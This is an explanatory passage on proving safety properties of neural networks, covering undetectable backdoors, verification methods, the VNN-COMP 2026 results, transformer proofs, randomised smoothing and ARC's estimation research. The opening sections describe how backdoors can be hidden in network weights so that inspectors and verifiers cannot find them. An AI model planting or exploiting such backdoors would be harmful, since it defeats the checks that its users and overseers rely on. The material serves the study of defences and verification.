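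Another backdoor is designed to stay hidden even from an inspector who sees all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company trains the network exactly as agreed, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these weights from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A similar backdoor for another kind of one-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption.

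Suppose an efficient, sound verifier is designed to certify that small changes to an input never flip a network's decision. It must reject the backdoored networks. Because it cannot distinguish them from honestly trained ones, it must also reject nearly all of those, even if they are perfectly robust.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note a weakness in the lattice construction: people without the key can efficiently find attacks stronger than the backdoor. Their own construction works for deep networks, and even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored networks from those without a backdoor. The key lets its holder make a large change to any input while hardly affecting the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs that differ this much but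 give nearly the same output. The construction requires whole-number inputs, a random first layer that compresses them and stays fixed during training, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For language models, they discuss a 2024 construction that is far from practical, and in which even the models without a backdoor contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

One partial defence is that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. This does not help much if the bank also relies on the company to design the procedure.

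*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting whole numbers within a fixed range, wrapping round at the end, is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55 per cent of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An error planted at one particular pair of numbers does no harm, because the program hardly ever receives that pair. The method needs the true answers to have a suitable structure, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function, and there is no obvious equivalent for recognising pedestrians.

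*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples cannot hide a backdoor this well. If training on those labels teaches a model when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same condition. The defender needs full access to the model and representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get. The result does not apply to attackers who control the random numbers or the weights, as in the 2022 lattice construction.

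### Programs built to be proved

The halting results are about verifiers that must handle any program they receive, but an engineer can choose which program to write. Even when a question is undecidable for programs in general, people can often answer it for a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny five-state programs that experts in 2016 believed, but could not prove, would never stop. In 2024 a volunteer project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every five-state program with a proof checked in the proof assistant Coq.

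In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from components with proofs and combining them only in ways that preserve the proved property. They also propose a filter. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, so a second program, which they call a judge, can check each output and replace any it rejects with an approved default. Every output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network computes, but the judge is hard to write.

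An AI agent calls its model in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), their preprint, claims that guaranteed stopping makes other properties decidable too, but this is true only if the inputs are also limited. For example, a controller could take any number n, run M for n steps and order 6 units if M has stopped by then. The controller always stops, but whether it ever breaks the rule depends on whether M ever stops. If inputs are L bits long, a verifier could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them, though Melo and colleagues accept that this is usually impractical.

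Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that such a check covers one finite system, and that no algorithm can certify safety for all finite systems. But a town that installs one controller needs a proof only about that controller and any successors it permits.

A sound verifier rejects some safe programs. For example, a simple one might accept a controller only if no order above 5 appears anywhere in its code.

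| Controller | Does it ever order more than 5? | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | No | Accepts |
| If x² is negative, order 8; otherwise order 3 | No | Rejects |
| If x is above 90, order 8; otherwise order 3 | Yes | Rejects |
| Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards; order 8 on finding one that is not the sum of two primes | Only if Goldbach's conjecture is false | Rejects |

A better verifier could use the fact that squares are never negative to accept the second controller. Accepting the last controller, adapted from an example of Pérez-Acle's, requires a proof of a conjecture that was still open when that paper appeared. A sound verifier will still reject some safe programs, no matter how many facts engineers add.

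Rejecting a safe program usually just makes more work for an engineer, who can delete the useless branch or cap every order at 5. Sometimes it also reduces performance, if the rejected program was the better one. Pérez-Acle tried a similarly crude rule on every possible machine of a few states. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful sound methods did much better on short programs, certifying 98.2 per cent of the 483,641 programs with at most four instructions. Operating systems already accept that some safe programs will be rejected. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe.

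A system can keep improving even if its verifier rejects some good programs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that judges a system's changes to itself. Over an endless series of changes, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite number, and the probabilities of accepting a good one must add up to infinity. A sound verifier would meet both conditions even if it accepted only one good change in a hundred.

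Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could be any use to a superintelligence, because it would have to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world. But a system can run arbitrary programs and still have provable limits. For example, the proof that the seL4 microkernel does not leak secrets holds whatever programs it runs, under the proof's stated assumptions.

The theorems rule out a universal checker that could always decide correctly whether any AI system, from any developer, is safe, but they still allow someone to build a powerful system together with a proof of its safety. Today's large networks are an awkward case because nobody designed them so that their safety could be proved. A proof about a single pass through such a network is possible in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it requires.

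## Proving properties of a trained network

A specification for a trained network usually has two parts, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a tank controller, the region could be every level from 0 to 100, and the condition could be that the network's output never exceeds 5 units. The region contains infinitely many levels, so a verifier has to calculate with whole ranges of numbers. A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show how.

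### A network small enough to verify by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a range of values through each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same bounds hold for h₂, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. They can't both reach 2, since h₁ does so only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ only if x₂ is −1.

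A better method, linear relaxation, replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. When z ranges from −2 to 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

The x₂ terms cancel, and y is at most 3. This would prove a limit of 3, but not one of 2.5.

The remaining slack comes from not knowing which units are active, so the verifier takes the possibilities separately.

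- **h₁ inactive.** Then y = h₂, which is at most 2.
- **h₁ active.** Now h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the straight line for h₂ still allows y to reach 3. The verifier has to split this case again.
  - **h₂ active.** Then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - **h₂ inactive.** Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the specification. The bound is exact, because y is 2 when both inputs are 1. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, but the proof needed only three final cases, because the first case did not need splitting.

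### The general method and its cost

The leading tools follow the same steps on a much larger scale, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain. Carrying bounds through the layers is known as bound propagation. If a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

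ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A second line, λz, lies below the ReLU for any slope λ from 0 to 1, and tools adjust these slopes to get the tightest bound. The verifier works back from the output, substituting the lines layer by layer until it has one linear formula in the original inputs. It is easy to maximize this formula over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger value.

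If the bound meets the specification, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, computes new bounds for each part, and drops any part whose bound meets the specification. This procedure is called branch and bound. Tools also search for an input that violates the specification, since one such input disproves the property. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, at least with exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

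Splitting can take a very long time, because n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. But a unit needs no splitting if its input has the same sign throughout the region, so a smaller region usually leaves fewer units undecided. This is one reason so much work concerns local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same answer for every input close to a particular example. Depth makes the problem harder, because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with plain intervals inside two networks with 256 units per layer, the output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in the four-layer network and up to 792 in the six-layer one.

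No method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether clauses such as "a or b or not c" can all be true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit per clause, their sum is 0 exactly when every clause is true. Two more units per variable can check that each input is 0 or 1 rather than something in between, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only at those two values.

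A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and on thousands of problems in scheduling and circuit design that can be translated into 3-SAT. Most computer scientists believe that no such verifier exists. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and many individual puzzles are easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 networks that encoded random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

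### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Katz and colleagues presented the verifier Reluplex in the same 2017 paper. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and splits a ReLU only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice.

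One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Like the limits on the tank, this property covers a range of situations and uses quantities that engineers can measure. Engineers check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of active and inactive units, but good bounds rule out nearly all of them without examining them individually.

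Proofs about small networks with clear physical inputs are now fairly routine. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied networks with up to 262,000 parameters that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Seven tools solved all 62 checks on them.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time or gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Time limits range from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an hour for one aerospace benchmark.

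*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports results for seven tools ranked on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 checks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both years. In the main track, it solved 2,575 checks in 2025 and 3,164 of 3,373 (94 per cent) in 2026. The benchmarks changed, so the totals don't measure progress directly.

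These are some of its results for 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
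| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and the tool proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they account for 77 of the winner's 209 unsolved checks. No tool proved any properties of the traffic-sign networks, which reduce numbers to plus or minus 1.

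The 94 per cent depends heavily on which checks people submitted. For some of the image benchmarks, the designers had removed examples that basic bound propagation could verify, which made the test harder. But many of the networks had been trained to be easier to verify, which tends to make them less accurate. One network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, while ordinary networks can get well over 95 per cent. For only 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the proven share was only 35.5 per cent for the best of the competition's networks. Across six networks with this kind of training, about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

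SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits a problem into smaller ones. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for the winner. Much of the difference probably comes from branch and bound, the method that does this splitting. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 checks with no wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

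### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. These totals combine false proofs with counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. A false proof is much worse, because it can lead someone to rely on an unsafe network.

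False proofs are also harder to notice. Nobody knows the right answer to most checks in advance, so the organisers discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In one benchmark, the designers planted counterexamples that standard searches miss. SuperSimple found none of them, PyRAT found 7 and α,β-CROWN found 45. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer checks, far more than the winner's 123. This may be a real advance, but false proofs there could easily go unnoticed because the designers had removed nearly all the examples with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

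A verifier is a large program, often with code for graphics processors, and all of it belongs to the trusted base. Verifiers can reduce how much code must be trusted by producing a certificate for each result. For the network with two units, the certificate would list the three final cases with a line of algebra for each, and a very simple program could check it. The organisers named such certificates as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026 but do not yet require them.

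### Networks that control something

Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on how they move and what ACAS Xu advises throughout the encounter, so one correct piece of advice does not show that they will. Engineers could propagate bounds from each step to the next, but the slack in those bounds builds up over time, just as it does over layers.

The tank invariant avoids this problem. The equation x′ = x + u − d contains only addition and subtraction, so an engineer can add it as one more layer to a network that chooses the inflow u. The specification is that for every level x from 7 to 100 and every demand d from 0 to 3, the output satisfies 7 ≤ x′ ≤ 100. This is an ordinary property of a single pass through a somewhat larger network. If it holds, the tank stays within its limits for as long as it runs.

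The 2026 competition included 12 networks of this kind with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each combines a controller, a description of how the controlled system moves, and a learned certificate that marks which states are safe. The verifier has to show that every state marked safe satisfies the constraints and leads only to other states marked safe. Three tools settled all 12, proving this property for six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

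Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The proof uses a learned quantity that must fall at every step, much as the energy of a swinging pendulum falls through friction. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 checks, and the next best tool settled nine. But the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, to make the problem easier for verifiers. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only as far as the network imitates its motion accurately.

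### Rounding errors

Verification methods usually treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round the results. The standard 32-bit floating-point format holds about seven significant digits, so between 67 million and 134 million it can represent only multiples of 8.

Suppose a network takes the intended order for the tank, adds 100,000,000 in one layer and subtracts it in the next. In exact arithmetic the order is unchanged, so a simple proof shows that an intended order from 0 to 5 never becomes more than 5. But on a computer that rounds 100,000,005 to 100,000,008, an intended order of 5 becomes 8. The proof is mathematically correct, but it applies to exact arithmetic rather than to the calculation the computer performs.

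Rounding also depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between processors. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the tools twice, once requiring an exact violation and once also accepting counterexamples that fell short of one by up to a millionth. The tools had 62 wrong answers in total under the exact rule and 495 under the looser one, because some of the extra counterexamples contradicted other tools' proofs.

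For 2026 the organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and used it to check every counterexample. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases, because the reference software also rounds.

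A verifier can protect its calculations from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only on ordinary processors, and most of the leading tools rely on graphics processors. Engineers also have to allow for rounding in the deployed network. If they can bound that error, they can allow for it by proving a stricter limit than they need. Rounding could break a property that barely holds, but the network with two units has plenty of room, because its proven maximum is 2, its limit is 2.5, and rounding would change y by less than a millionth.

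### How far proofs about transformers go

Language models are transformers, networks in which each word's representation draws on those of other words. A component called an attention head gives every word a weight and takes a weighted average. To find the weights, it multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then rescales the results to be positive and add up to 1. These operations are harder than a ReLU to enclose between straight lines. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, classify about 60 per cent of images correctly, and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. The checks allowed each colour value to change by only one step out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 checks unsolved.

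Better bounds are making more proofs possible. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report many proofs that existing methods could not produce, and the new method's advantage grows with the depth of the network. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so a tie would bring the total to at least 1.2. When the sum has to be 1, the first weight is always at least 0.2 greater than the second.

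With this method, Zhang and colleagues studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose small version has 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in its first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences in which a name appears twice and let every number that represents the words shift by up to 0.0005. For one head, they proved that the word with the greatest weight stays the same in all 60 sentences, but for the other they could prove it in only one. The proofs are strict, but they cover only the attention in one layer and only tiny changes. By the researchers' own calibration, even a shift of 0.002 is only about 7 per cent of what it takes to turn a word into its nearest neighbour, so none of the shifts covered by the proofs produces a different sentence.

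They also calculate bounds for all of GPT-2, up to its prediction of the next word, but beyond the first layer they estimate the error of a linear approximation from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but this does not prove that the bounds hold. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 per cent of the attention patterns it examined and took about 45 minutes per example.

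Other work on models of this size proves something narrower or changes the model first. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program. The paper then proves several properties of that mechanism over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs a verifier on open-weight language models, including GPT-2, one block at a time. It bounds how far each block can differ from a more interpretable replacement near particular inputs. This result is closer to interpretability research than to a safety guarantee.

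None of these results comes close to proving a property of everything GPT-2 might write. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is about 1,400 times as large as the small version of GPT-2.

### Size and specification are separate obstacles

Better engineering can reduce the problem of size. For example, Vorobyov and Ilyushin stored the weights in pieces on two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks and gave exactly the same bounds. An infinitely fast verifier would settle all of the winner's 209 unsolved checks, but it still could not check the rule that a chatbot "gives no dangerous help", because nobody can write this rule as a region of inputs and a condition on outputs.

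The inputs would have to include every request for dangerous help. A vocabulary of 32,000 words allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 words, and the dangerous ones do not form a box or any other simple shape. People can reword a request, translate it, or divide it into questions that each look innocent. The outputs are no easier to specify, because in one pass a language model produces only a score for each possible next word, while the danger lies in the complete reply and in what the reader does with it.

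Local robustness avoids these questions by using the network's answer to one example as the standard. It requires the network to give the same answer to every nearby input, whatever that answer is. If a model gives dangerous help in the example, a proof of robustness shows that it also does so for every nearby input.

The competition's text benchmark comes closer to a useful safety property. One of its networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The designers generated variations of each such question with the same meaning and used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing these lists and required the network to classify every point inside it as such a question. A second network does the same for medical questions. Of the 1,080 boxes in the benchmark, 418 passed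 and 662 contained a counterexample.

A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to anything a person could type. A new wording of the question may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not cover it. The proofs cover only the classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each, and not the language model that turns sentences into numbers or the chatbot that writes the reply.

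## Weaker guarantees for larger networks

Exact verifiers still struggle with vision transformers of 76,000 parameters, and people already use models many thousands of times larger. For these larger models, researchers look for weaker guarantees. Each method replaces the missing proof with an assumption about the inputs, the network's internals, the world, or the kind of question the model answers. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

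### What a clean test record shows

Testers can run a model of any size without knowing anything about its weights. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and they try n inputs drawn independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a larger p, a clean record would take even more luck. So n clean trials show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails on less than about 3/n of inputs.

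Ten thousand clean runs give a limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. A limit of one in a billion takes three billion clean runs, and a service that answers a billion messages a day could still have one failure a day at that rate. The testers also need a detector that recognises failures. *Low Probability Estimation* is a post by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to predict AI failures from a network's internal workings. It considers testers who have such a detector but can do only 10,000 runs. They will probably never see a catastrophe much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

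The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a model fails whenever a message mentions an obscure software bug, which one message in ten billion does. The model would probably pass three billion tests without a failure. If the bug makes the news and one message in a thousand mentions it, the failure rate rises ten-million-fold, even though the model is the same. An attacker can also choose inputs that cause a failure. The backdoored loan network of Goldwasser and colleagues would pass any number of random tests, but the holder of the key could still change its decision on the first try.

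After three billion test runs without a failure, a developer could therefore claim that the model fails less than once in a billion on messages like the test messages. This method works for the largest existing models, but it doesn't support the same claim about other kinds of messages.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does hold against an attacker who can make only small changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out this guarantee for images in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the range of possible noisy copies largely overlaps with the original range, so the vote can't change much.

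The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning answer from those that don't, and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. Suppose 90 per cent of the copies get the winning answer. On a bell curve, 90 per cent of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the image is 1.28σ from the boundary. The attacker has to push it that far to bring the vote down to half. In general, the answer is safe within a radius of

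R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the winning share and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

The system estimates p by sampling, so the 3/n rule applies again. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, p is above 0.9997 at 95 per cent confidence, and the radius is 3.4σ. If a million copies all get the same answer, the radius is still only 4.5σ. Stronger noise increases σ, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p.

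Language doesn't fit this scheme well because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, there is no way to add a little noise to a word. One substitute is to hide random words. Suppose a message has 20 words and each copy shows the model only five of them. Changing one word affects a quarter of the copies, so an answer with more than 75 per cent of the vote keeps its majority whichever word the attacker changes. This method runs the language model a great many times for each message, and *CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce that computation.

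*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer questions about images. Such a model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, so a separate classifier has to sort the replies, for example into harmful and harmless, with a known limit on its error rate. By their analysis, the method can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss. This makes it practical for state-of-the-art vision-language models, which are far larger than any network that exact verification has handled.

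This justifies the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that no change to the image smaller than R alters the answer. The claim applies to one image at a time, and to the voting system, not the bare network. Like local robustness, it doesn't show that the answer is good.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Testing and voting use no knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge to prove a lower limit on how often a network is right across all its inputs.

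"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they get 99.92 per cent of lists right. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible lists and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and lists of ten numbers would require checking about 10¹⁸ cases.

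To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down, and copies whatever it attends to. In the list 5, 61, 60, 2, most of the weight falls on 61, and the order hardly matters. A proof can therefore focus on simple lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. If the model gets the simple lists related to 5, 61, 60, 2 right, even in the worst order, it also gets that list right.

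This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. A proof that relies more on the explanation takes about a sixteenth of that work but guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

The shorter proofs guarantee lower accuracy because they rely on an incomplete explanation of the network, and a proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.3, but the proof must allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of errors the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. In one of their proofs, using a cruder bound on a single unexplained part reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 63 per cent to about 0.0003 per cent.

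A short proof with a tight bound is also good evidence that the explanation behind it is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing explanations and cites further papers on them from 2024 and 2025. The method has made less progress as a source of safety guarantees. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that it does not yet scale to the kinds of models in that paper's experiments.

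Gross and colleagues proved that one of the small transformers is right on at least 95 per cent of all possible inputs. The same guarantee for a chatbot would be less reassuring, because the other 5 per cent could include every dangerous request.

### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

ARC's researchers want to treat everything unexplained as ordinary noise until someone finds a reason not to, instead of assuming the worst about it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) base this on a simple default. If nobody knows how two quantities are related, they estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

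Prime numbers show how this works. Of the first million whole numbers, 78,498 are prime, or 7.85 per cent. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime were independent events, both would happen about 0.0785² × 1,000,000, or 6,160, times. Noticing that every prime above 2 is odd doubles the estimate to 12,320, because x + 2 is then odd as well and so twice as likely to be prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on bring the estimate down to about 8,140, close to the true count of 8,169.

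The same first step also gives an estimate of 6,160 pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The estimate was thousands of times too high, and the calculation contained no sign of the error. Christiano and colleagues accept this limitation. Their probabilities account for chance but not for an argument that nobody has thought of yet.

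A proof verifier can't assess a claim until it has a proof. What they call a *heuristic estimator* would always give a number and revise it as it received new arguments. They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting ordinary proofs, and in 2022 they knew of none that had all six. They don't require each new argument to improve the estimate. For example, the doubling above made the estimate worse, although the reason for it was valid.

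Suppose a model causes a disaster only when two internal conditions coincide, and each occurs on one input in 100,000. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated rate is one disaster in ten billion inputs. Supporting that estimate by testing would take 30 billion test runs without a disaster. But if a hidden trigger sets off both conditions, the true rate is one in 100,000, so the value of ARC's approach for safety depends on finding such triggers.

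In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of predicting a network's outputs from its weights at least as well as random sampling does. The estimates have to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they can't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 random numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from a half and corrects the count only for the 100 numbers it has checked, so its estimate stays at almost exactly 50 per cent, which is much closer to the truth.

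Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) produced the main result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random weights without running the networks on any input. Their method describes the values in one layer by their averages, spreads and correlations, adds corrections for how far they depart from a bell curve, and calculates the same description for the next layer. For networks of a fixed depth whose units compute polynomials, they proved that the best version needs only about 1/n as much computation as sampling for the same small error, where n is the number of units per layer.

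In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units (about 330,000 weights), the best versions needed 10 to 100 times less arithmetic than sampling. The advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The code is also often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised it.

The gap was wider for rare events, which matter more for safety. With the computing budget of 5,695 sample runs, sampling gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 5,695. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than that with a typical error below 30 per cent.

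All of this depends on the weights being random. Training creates structure that makes the presumption of independence fail, as evenness did for x and x + 1. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights, is still missing and will probably be much harder. However, a 2025 talk, also called *Low probability estimation*, describes rare-event estimation methods that beat plain sampling on trained transformers with one to four layers.

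ARC plans to monitor all of training because inspecting only a finished network's weights might not reveal how it works. This may not be enough, because the lattice backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is already in the random weights when training begins. A monitor would also have to control how those initial weights are generated.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises a different objection. An explanation of limited size has to divide its detail among everything the network does, and Matolcsi thought that nobody knew how to do this. ARC replied in 2026 that its current plan no longer needs this division, because it uses a family of estimators, one for each computing budget. That reply is hard to assess until ARC explains a trained network with these estimators.

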